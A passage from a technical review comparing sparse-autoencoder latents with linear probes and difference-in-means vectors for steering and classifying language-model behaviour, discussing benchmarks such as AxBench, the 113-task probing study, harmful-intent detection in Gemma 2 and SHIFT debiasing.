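which is the average change in the output measure $M$ for a very small step along the decoder direction. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient $\nabla M$, and the same gradient serves for every latent. In the toy case, it would be 0.1 for insults and 2 for the angry-reply latent, if $M$ is the log-odds of an angry reply.

They tested attribution on SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming a country's capital. $M$ was the log-probability of the correct answer. They first used an importance test to pick candidate latents for each task. The latent with the largest steering effect ranked first by attribution in 16 of 28 cases, by the importance test in 3, and by a linear probe's coefficient in 1.

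When a latent was switched off, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. The probe's figures are below 50% because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. Their probe reads only the last token. In three of the four models, it almost entirely missed the effects of about a third of the selected latents, mostly because those latents never fire on that token. Probes that averaged over positions missed less but still overestimated the effects.

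Attribution is reliable only for small interventions. It still predicted effects well when the step was as large as the latent's highest observed value, but at five times that size the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. Steering experiments often use even larger steps. The output score, for example, is computed by raising a latent by ten times the largest latent value on the token and running the model to measure the effect, which avoids assuming a constant slope. A team could use gradients to shorten the list of candidates and then test the remaining latents at the strength it plans to use.

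### Strength

A weak vector can look like a badly chosen one. He and colleagues' ablation may be an example. They use the F-statistic to pick 128 latents, reduce these further with 50 linear probes, and then train a steering vector $v$ over the latents that remain. The vector starts as the difference between the classes' average latent values, $\mu^+-\mu^-$, scaled to length 1. The training loss includes

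$$\lVert z+v-\mu^+\rVert^2-\lVert z+v-\mu^-\rVert^2$$

as well as a language-modelling loss, which keeps the text fluent, and an L1 penalty. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote text that should have been positive in sentiment, they found the following.

| Version | Succeeded | Incoherent or off the task |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Selected latents, no training | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Trained without the language-modelling loss | 28.6% | 43.3% |
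| Fully trained | 63.2% | 13.3% |

Selection contributed 1.4 percentage points and training almost 50, but some of the gain from training may come from extra steering strength. Expanding the squares in the loss leaves $-2v\cdot(\mu^+-\mu^-)$ plus terms that do not involve $v$. The gradient is the same for every text and points along the starting vector, so this part of the loss can only make $v$ longer. The ten largest entries of the trained vector, which He and colleagues list, are enough to give it a length above 9. Too much strength could also explain the incoherent text in the third row. Testing the untrained vector at a range of strengths would show how much of the gain comes from strength alone.

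The fully trained vector also beat a difference in means, which succeeded 45.6% of the time. None of the baselines was a vector trained by gradient descent on the raw activations, so the comparison does not show whether the SAE helped. The results for ReFT-r1 suggest that training a direction can make a large difference even without an SAE.

### Steering with several latents

If a concept is split across latents, steering with one of them leaves out the rest. How much this matters depends on what the combined vector adds to a difference in means. Each activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error $e$, so averaging over the toxic and clean comments and subtracting gives

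$$v=\sum_i\big(\bar z_i^{+}-\bar z_i^{-}\big)\,d_i+\big(\bar e^{+}-\bar e^{-}\big)$$

Adding up the decoder directions of all the latents, each weighted by the difference in its mean activation between the two sets of comments, gives the ordinary difference-in-means vector, minus the part in the SAE's reconstruction errors. Keeping only the top latents removes the others' contributions from that vector, which helps if the discarded latents carry accidental differences between the two sets and hurts if they carry toxicity.

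Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared four scoring rules on detoxification, sentiment and knowledge conflicts, where a question's context contradicts what the model learned in training. They weighted each latent by its average activation, which is close to the formula above. As they raised the number of latents from 100 to 1,500, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell. The ranking within the top latents was not ideal either. When they replaced the lower half of a top-100 list with latents drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150, some of the 32 random versions did better than the original, though a few would be expected to do so by chance.

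For each high-scoring latent, their proposed remedy adds the latents from somewhat further down the list whose decoder directions are most similar to it, and gives less weight to the less similar ones. The idea is that when an SAE has split a concept across several latents, some of them score badly because they fire rarely, although they would steer in the same direction.

| Success at detoxification | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
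|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Difference in means, no SAE | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Linear probe's direction | 71.4% | 63.5% |
| Latents by difference in mean activation | 80.8% | 73.8% |
| The same, with neighbours | 85.3% | 73.8% |
| Latents by mutual information | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| The same, with neighbours | 77.8% | 75.5% |

Mutual information measures how much a latent's value reveals about the behavior. Neighbours helped in all 24 combinations of model, task and scoring rule, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. Gains on the larger Gemma 3 12B were also mostly small, and one result fell slightly.

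The gap between the SAE vectors and the plain difference in means is larger, at least on Llama 2. This is better evidence for SAEs than the 2026 reply provides, because both methods steer towards the same concept. But the results vary by task. On knowledge conflicts with Gemma 2 2B, the plain difference in means succeeded 60.3% of the time, more than any of the four scoring rules without neighbours. On sentiment with Llama 2, choosing latents by difference in mean activation gave 59.7% success and a fluency score of 3.98, while the plain difference in means gave 45.0% and 4.37. The chosen latents may have succeeded more often partly because they steered more strongly, which would also explain the lower fluency.

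Labels may also select latents that are unrelated to toxicity. Of the five latents ranked highest for detoxification by difference in mean activation, two have descriptions about anger or vulgarity. The descriptions of the other three concern creativity in art and design, differing perspectives in relationships, and medical test results. These descriptions may be wrong, or the latents may respond to subjects that happened to differ between the toxic and clean texts. Liu and colleagues note that their method rarely finds meaningful neighbours for latents like these, so it cannot repair a poor initial selection.

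Cho and colleagues combine latents across layers instead. They compare the single latent most correlated with success, the best latent from every layer, and a pruned set of only the latents that improved results on validation questions. Each latent's strength is its average value on the answers the model got right. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), refusal of harmful requests (HarmBench) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

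| | MMLU | HarmBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.2% | 46.6% | 54.4% |
| One latent | 53.0% | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| One latent per layer | 55.5% | 73.8% | 40.3% |
| Pruned set | 54.7% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| Difference in means | 55.1% | 43.1% | – |

On two of these tasks, steering one latent per layer did much better than steering a single latent, but total steering strength also rises with the number of latents. A single latent at a higher strength would have been a useful comparison. On MMLU, the difference in means was within the variation between runs.

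Much of the MMLU gain comes from answering in the right format. The unsteered model scored 55.4% when forced to choose A, B, C or D, compared with 56.3% for steering in the same run. Cho and colleagues point out that steering kept most of its gain when they removed latents for punctuation and formatting, but its score of 55.1% was then slightly below that of the unsteered model with the forced format.

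In their controls, steering random latents or latents chosen with shuffled labels lowered MMLU accuracy to about 6%. The paper calls this near chance, but guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. The controls show that not every set of latents would help, which is an easier test to pass than beating a difference in means.

They found that subtracting latents that correlated with wrong answers either made little difference or damaged the model, and on one test of social bias accuracy fell from 75% to 12%. Turning up latents associated with good answers worked better. The toxicity team might therefore do better to look for latents that are active when the model replies politely to an insult and turn them up, rather than take the more obvious approach of turning down a toxicity latent.

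### Side effects

Steering can raise the success rate while also producing more unusable output, meaning text that is incoherent or irrelevant. He et al. applied their trained vectors to new datasets without retraining. On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, success at producing positive text rose from 20.2% to 37.8%, but unusable output also rose, from 16.7% to 28.7%. When they steered Llama towards false answers on the TruthfulQA question set, success rose from 32.4% to 48.9% and unusable output from 9.8% to 41.3%. Only 13.3% of the output had been unusable on their original sentiment data, so a steering strength that is safe for one kind of text may be too high for another.

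Cho and colleagues define a method's side-effect ratio as the number of answers it turns from right to wrong, divided by the number whose correctness changes. On MMLU, steering with one latent per layer fixed 697 answers and broke 182, a ratio of 0.21. Fine-tuning fixed 1,616 and broke 1,108, a ratio of 0.41, for nearly the same net gain. Steering with the difference in means had a ratio of 0.27, so most of the advantage over fine-tuning doesn't depend on the SAE.

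For safety, the most informative test varies the steering strength and also measures refusals of harmless requests. In one run on Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues multiplied all the latents' strengths by the same factor.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 (default) | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
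| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

The harmless requests come from XSTest, which contains safe prompts that sound dangerous and some unsafe ones. At the default strength, the model refused nine times as many harmless requests as before, although the paper concludes that over-refusal stays low. The overall XSTest score barely changed, presumably because the model also refused more of the unsafe prompts.

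Increasing steering from zero to half strength raised correct refusals by 8 points and mistaken refusals by 7. Increasing it from half strength to the default raised correct refusals by another 6 points and mistaken refusals by another 12. A team that tuned strength only on harmful requests would choose the default or higher, and would not see the rise in mistaken refusals in its MMLU scores.

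## Comparison with probes on detection and classification

A team that only wants to detect toxicity, not steer the model, can compare the two approaches directly by fitting a linear probe to the raw activations and a second classifier to SAE latents, using the same labels, and scoring both on new comments. In *AxBench*, the probe scored slightly higher in this kind of comparison, but the labels were balanced and mostly correct, which suits a probe well. Latents seem more likely to help when labels are scarce or wrong, or when the comments change after training.

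### What latents could add

An activation $x$ is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error $e$, so a probe's score splits into

$$w\cdot x=w\cdot b_{\text{pre}}+\sum_i (w\cdot d_i)\,z_i+w\cdot e$$

A linear classifier on all the latents can reproduce everything except the last term. If the SAE drops something the probe relies on, the classifier may be unable to recover it. But each latent has a firing threshold, so the classifier can also respond to things a linear probe cannot, such as whether a property exceeds some level.

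The main argument for using latents is that they should reduce overfitting. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a probe trained on 16 labelled comments can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. If a few latents represent toxicity, a classifier restricted to them has fewer ways to fit chance differences between the groups.

But choosing those latents also uses the labels. Suppose that eight of the 16 comments are toxic, and that each of 131,072 latents fires on half of all comments at random. A given latent has a 1 in 65,536 chance of firing on all eight toxic comments and none of the others, so about two useless latents will look like perfect detectors. Real latents fire less often and not at random, so the actual number will differ, but larger dictionaries still offer more chances for such accidents.

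### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting toxic chat messages, hate speech, front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. For each text, they took the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and ran it through Gemma Scope SAEs. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network, all using the raw activation.

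For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, because trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would favor the SAEs unfairly. They did this once with only the raw-activation methods available and once with the SAE probes added. If an SAE probe has the best validation score but scores 0.88 on the test, and the method it displaced would have scored 0.89, adding SAEs lowers the recorded score by 0.01.

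With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, validation picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The harder conditions gave similar results.

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
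| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

Validation scores are misleading when the validation labels are wrong or the test texts differ, so the last two rows directly compare one SAE probe with logistic regression.

One of the shifted tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. A toxicity latent that depended on English insults would fail in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues also removed latents whose descriptions a language model judged irrelevant. This raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

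The core results also replicated on Llama 3.1 8B, and in a comparison of eight SAE designs, the newer ones showed no statistically significant improvement. All of these SAEs were trained without labels, so the study tests selecting latents after training, not training them on labels.

### Wrong labels and stronger baselines

In CoLA, a dataset of sentences that people have marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent seemed more accurate than the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that when a latent for ungrammatical text disagreed with a label, the label often looked wrong. They had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and that probe agreed more often than logistic regression on the raw activations. A single latent has little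 capacity to fit mistakes in the labels.

The latent was useful for finding suspect labels, but it was not a better grammar detector overall. Across all the sentences, the three classifiers were about equally accurate when judged by the vote. The latent must therefore have done worse on the sentences whose labels were right. There are three times as many of these, so a one-point deficit on them offsets a three-point lead on the sentences whose labels the vote contradicted.

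The choice of baseline matters most when the evidence can appear anywhere in a text, such as one slur in a long comment. Bricken and colleagues' classifiers for harmful biology prompts used each latent's highest value across the prompt, and they beat classifiers that used the highest value of each component of the raw activations. The highest value is much less informative for a component than for a latent, because individual components seldom correspond to anything interpretable.

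A fairer baseline learns which tokens to read. Kantamneni and colleagues used an attention probe, which has two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$:

$$\text{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

The attention probe uses one vector to set how much each token counts and another to set what to look for there. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's highest value across tokens raised this to 19.6%, but adding the attention probe to the baselines lowered it to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 tasks out of 46, although the paper gives the number of tasks as 60, so the differences come from only a few datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early gains for SAEs repeatedly disappeared during the project once the researchers found a strong baseline.

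### Harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more in-depth study of a single task, for which they adapted their SAEs. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts, including harmful ones with a jailbreak and harmful-sounding ones with an instruction that made them innocuous, such as a request to count the words. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocuous instructions.

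On these unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe did better than classifiers that used only a few latents. The team had expected the reverse, because the classifiers would have less room to learn accidental patterns. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 latents fitted it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

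Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so they fine-tuned them on conversations that included the model's own replies. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked about as well. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some latents so they could learn something new. The frequency argument from the section on task data implies that those prompts should help somewhat, but Smith and colleagues warn that their measurements may be too noisy to show a gain.

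They also fitted probes to the SAE's reconstructions, which measures how much the missing term $w\cdot e$ matters. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, this lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning on chat data reduced the drop on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039, recovering about a fifth of the loss. The chat data therefore seems to have helped mostly by concentrating the concept in fewer latents, while much of the information the SAE had discarded stayed lost.

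The baseline of 0.999 complicates the result because it leaves almost no room for another method to do better. The probe also benefited from the SAE. In an early run, one of the best latents turned out to detect question marks, because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. This helped the team correct that and other formatting differences before training the final probes.

It is also unclear whether the failure reflects a flaw in the SAEs. They may have failed to learn the right concepts, or harmful intent, as these datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Commenting on the post, Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not give better sparse classifiers. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. Neel Nanda, the post's last author,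 replied that a large performance gap still means the SAEs had not found the right concept. The toxicity team can leave that dispute open, since the probe was the better detector on either view.

### A dictionary built from known attributes

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs with a dictionary made entirely from labels. Their task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name of the recipient, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first. For each value $v$ of an attribute, the dictionary has the vector

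$$u_v=\bar x_v-\bar x$$

where $\bar x_v$ is the average activation over prompts with that value and $\bar x$ is the average over all prompts. The reconstruction of an activation is $\bar x$ plus the three vectors that apply to its prompt. Averaging works here because the attributes are independent of each other. For correlated attributes, Makelov and colleagues recommend a regression, which is also what El Harzli and colleagues' later method amounts to.

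To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, the researchers subtracted Mary's vector and added Anna's. They then checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did with activations from a prompt that contained Anna. The answers agreed more than 80% of the time wherever in the model they made the edit. SAEs trained on prompts from the task could change which name came first, and to a small extent the recipient, but needed more latents. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more latents.

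As a control, Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task prompts with the decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts, so the ordinary SAEs had learned something real from the task data. But the frozen-decoder SAEs did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text.

The study's editing experiments test control, but the study also explains why a dictionary can lack a detector for something the model uses. In one part of the model, the activations carry both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and both affect the answer. SAEs trained on these activations had latents for many individual recipients but very few for the repeated names, across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. The recipients' vectors were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, more latents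 for the repeated names appeared. Squared error favors the larger of two directions, as in the earlier example of position and hostility, a bias that averages computed from labels do not have.

The labelled dictionary can serve as a benchmark but not as a detector, because building a reconstruction requires already knowing the prompt's attributes. The task also suits labels unusually well, since three attributes capture nearly everything relevant in each prompt, and no such list exists for online comments. Makelov and colleagues add that they did not tune their SAEs exhaustively.

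### Removing a cue without labels for it

Labels cannot teach a probe to distinguish two concepts, such as toxicity and politics, if they always occur together in the labelled data. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) studied a problem of this kind using the biographies of male professors and female nurses that Muhamed and colleagues also used. A classifier trained to recognise profession from these biographies learns mostly gender.

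Their method, SHIFT, finds the latents that most influence the classifier's output, 67 in this case. People then read the texts that activate each latent, look at the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession. They judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. Marks and colleagues set those 55 to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data. They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

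| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Probe on similarity to named concepts | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on biographies that included male nurses and female professors, although SHIFT itself used no such biographies and no gender labels. It relied instead on people's judgements about the latents. When Marks and colleagues chose 55 latents by their measured effect on gender in the balanced data, overall accuracy was the same, but accuracy on the worst group was only 62.9%.

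*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task is too easy to show that SAEs are useful. Switching off only the ten latents that read individual words, before the model has processed them in context, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. The task also did not require an SAE. A probe trained after deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies reached 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group, but it had to read an earlier layer than SHIFT used. At SHIFT's layer, its accuracy was 86.5%.

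Deleting words works because a short list covers most of the signs of gender. Such a list would be harder to write for politics, and harder still for one of Marks's examples, a model that gives the answer people believe instead of the answer its evidence supports. Both behaviors can earn the same reward throughout training, so the training labels do not separate them. Marks says the word-deletion result makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on complicated tasks, but he maintains that few other methods could even attempt them. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often, since a team willing to work on interpretability could collect better data instead.

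### Acting on a concept and finding one

Peng and colleagues reconcile the negative and positive results by distinguishing between acting on known concepts and searching for unknown ones. Their main example of a search is a study of which headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted engagement, and used a language model's descriptions of those latents as hypotheses. More of these hypotheses passed statistical tests than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

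Like Kantamneni and colleagues, this study uses labels to pick latents that differ between groups of texts. Kantamneni and colleagues use those latents to classify texts, so every miss counts as an error. This study uses them to find ideas, such as "headlines about protests do well", which researchers can check by labelling headlines for protests directly. The check doesn't require the latent, so its misses do little harm if it fired often enough to suggest the idea.

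The toxicity team could use an SAE first and then a probe. It might look for SAE latents that are more active on comments that users reported but its readers had marked as clean. If one of these latents fired on the polite messages of a harassment campaign, the readers could label a few hundred such messages, and the team could train a probe on those labels to detect others.

SHIFT does not fit neatly on either side of Peng and colleagues' division. It acts on gender, which is a known concept, but the latents were still useful because nobody had labels that separated gender from profession. Whether SAEs help therefore seems to depend more on whether labels are available than on whether someone can name the concept. Peng and colleagues do not rule out SAEs for known concepts, and they cite Arad and colleagues' steering results as one encouraging sign.

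The advantage of latents in searching is also smaller than it appears. In a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 that fired mainly on punctuation. The machine-written texts tended to end in a period and the human ones in a space. But when they ran a logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. They concede that latents can show several patterns separately, while a single classifier shows only the strongest, and that tools for describing latents already exist.

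### Comparisons still missing in 2026

Several papers from 2026 use Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks mainly to rank dictionaries against each other. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a plain SAE with one trained to keep information that simple classifiers can read from the activation. In one closely matched pair of SAEs for a small model, classifiers on five latents did 0.001 to 0.007 worse with the new method in all ten repeats. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that its more reproducible dictionaries come close to the best SAEs on these tasks. Neither result shows that latents beat a probe on raw activations.

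*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values still score well on sparse probing. A good score is therefore weak evidence that training found meaningful directions, and should be compared with the scores of these partly frozen SAEs as a second control.

*AnyBottle* (2026) comes closer to the comparison the toxicity team needs, because it fine-tunes a separate SAE for each dataset and then selects a small set of concepts. However, its linear-probe baseline takes the full set of SAE latents as input. Both the selected concepts and the baseline therefore lack any information the SAE has discarded, so comparing them cannot show the kind of loss that Smith and colleagues measured.

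Other studies compare SAEs with weaker baselines. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) suppressed concepts either through SAE latents or through single numbers in the model's activations. With the paper's own suppression method, the latents gave more precise results in 38 of 40 comparisons. A probe or a difference in means would be a much stronger baseline, because it can combine all of the activation's numbers.

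There is even less evidence for latents trained on labels. Of SCAR, M-SCAR, G-SAE and AlignSAE, only AlignSAE has a published comparison with a linear probe, and the two nearly tied on detection. A tie is likely when labels are plentiful, because a reserved latent's encoder row closely resembles a probe. The reconstruction loss could make a difference when labels are scarce, because it lets the SAE learn from unlabelled activations too. None of these papers tests this by varying the number of labels.

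Outside language models, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares plain SAE latents with linear probes. A probe predicted large errors in the estimated direction of a neutrino with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the paper's tests for that task. The paper treats probes as a way to measure how well a concept can be predicted, and latents as separate features to inspect.

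Laboratories have kept both SAEs and probes but given them different roles. Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and suggested using linear probes, which take little compute, to monitor advanced models for unsafe behavior. Google still released the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs later that year. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes choosing methods by how well they do on measurable safety-related tasks, and gives an example from Anthropic in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Anthropic's team was still developing SAEs in June 2026, when its research updates included a version that averages over whole conversation turns.

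## Testing whether a labelled latent matches something the model uses

A team can train a reserved latent for any property that a linear probe can read from the activations, whether or not the model uses that property. In the earlier example, the later layers did not use a token's position in the text, but a label loss with position labels would still produce a latent that tracked it accurately. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this about AlignSAE. They take their results as evidence that GPT-2 encodes the relations in a linearly readable form, but attribute the one-to-one match between relations and latents to the training objective.

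With few examples, a latent can perfectly match even randomly assigned labels, as a probe can. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one ReLU latent can fire on every example of a concept and on no other example exactly when the convex hulls of the concept's examples and the other examples do not meet. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so any split of up to 769 points in general position satisfies this condition.

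### What labels can settle

Without labels, a learner needs assumptions to recover the factors behind its data. Suppose hostility $z_1$ and informality $z_2$ are independent and both follow a bell curve with variance 1. Now define

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These two mixtures are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Any decoder that builds activations from $z_1$ and $z_2$ has a counterpart that builds the same activations from $u_1$ and $u_2$, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which pair is the real one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that similar mixtures exist for any two or more independent factors with a probability density. They also trained more than 12,000 autoencoders of six kinds on images. The random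 seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the kind of autoencoder, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

In a follow-up, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) found that a few labels helped considerably. They labelled 100 or 1,000 images and either used the labels to choose among finished models or added a cross-entropy loss on the latents, much as G-SAE does. With 100 fully labelled images, adding the loss gave the better result in 70.5% of trials. When they labelled only two factors per image, the figure was 50.0% with 100 images and 62.6% with 1,000. Partial labelling is closer to the toxicity team's situation, since nobody labels most of what a comment contains.

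*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) studies models that learn to generate data matching labelled examples. It proves that labelling one factor stops the other latents from changing that factor, but does not stop the factor's own latent from changing other things. An SAE lacks even the first guarantee, because its free latents can carry part of the labelled concept.

SAEs do make an assumption that the bell-curve example lacks, which is sparsity. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, work out when sparsity is enough. Suppose each activation is $x=Gc$, where the columns of $G$ are the concept directions and at most $s$ entries of $c$ are nonzero. The spark of $G$ is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If

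$$\mathrm{spark}(G)>2s$$

then the distribution of activations determines the concepts, apart from their order and scale. The factor of 2 arises because two different descriptions of one activation would differ in at most $2s$ entries, and those columns of $G$ would have to cancel out.

SCAR and G-SAE, with 2,048 active latents in 4,096 dimensions, can only just meet this condition, because twice 2,048 is 4,096 and a dictionary in 4,096 dimensions has a spark of at most 4,097. The result also assumes that concepts occur in every combination of up to $s$. The absorption example breaks this assumption because slurs never occurred there without toxicity, and two different dictionaries reconstructed the comments perfectly. Squires and Ravikumar note that ordinary SAEs do not enforce the spark condition and so lack the guarantee, although one can check whether a trained SAE meets the condition.

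Training may not find the answer even when the data determine it. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. This setup easily satisfies the condition. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a close variant called BatchTopK recovered only three directions. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7 to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

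### Do labels make latents reproducible?

SAEs trained with different random seeds learn partly different latents, so sparsity does not fully determine the dictionary in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* shows this on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and on the Llama model mentioned earlier. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same text in the same order and matched their latents one-to-one, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any other run. Some of these had clear, accurate descriptions, so a sensible description is little evidence that a latent would appear again in another run.

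Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a less pessimistic account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and used a looser matching rule, which counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had any latent with a similar decoder direction. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The latents that almost never reappeared contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, but together they spanned much the same subspace in each run, so the SAEs had apparently found the same region of activation space and divided it up differently.

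A label could settle one of those divisions. The cross-entropy for a single encoder row is convex, so different seeds can't end up in separate local minima. If the label loss dominates, every run should give the reserved latent nearly the same encoder row, and the latent should fire on nearly the same inputs. Its decoder direction, and so what it adds to the activation, may still vary because of leakage. The label loss does little to determine the free latents, so they should vary between runs about as much as they would without labels.

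Agreement across seeds is therefore weak evidence for a reserved latent, since two runs on the same coin-flip labels would also agree. The team should change the labelled sample as well as the seed, and compare decoder directions as well as detection scores, because Braun and colleagues' KL-only SAEs showed that similar scores don't guarantee similar directions.

### From new wording to control labels

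The table lists five tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Explanation it rules out | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The latent recognises particular phrases | It follows a cue that accompanies the concept throughout the dataset |
| Shifted data | The cue belongs to one dataset | The training method could fit almost any label |
| Control labels | The method's flexibility explains the score | The direction depends on the seed or the sample |
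| New seeds and labelled samples | Chance determined the direction | The model encodes the concept but does not use it |
| Steering against matched directions | Any push of that size would do the same | The push works by a route the model does not normally use |

AlignSAE's latents mostly passed the first test, even though the new questions replaced key words, for example "university" with "alma mater". But these questions were about the same 1,000 people and were just as direct as the original ones. Yang and colleagues also tried questions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but excluded them because many were too indirect for GPT-2.

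Shifted data are a harder test than new prompts from the same sources. The question-mark latent that Smith and colleagues found would have passed on such prompts, because only the harmless ones contained questions. Failure on shifted data is harder to interpret than success. The "living room" latent did not fire on French text, which could mean that the latent was poor or that the model represents the phrase separately in each language.

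Neither test shows how easily the same method would have learned a meaningless label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

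| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the network probe learns random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

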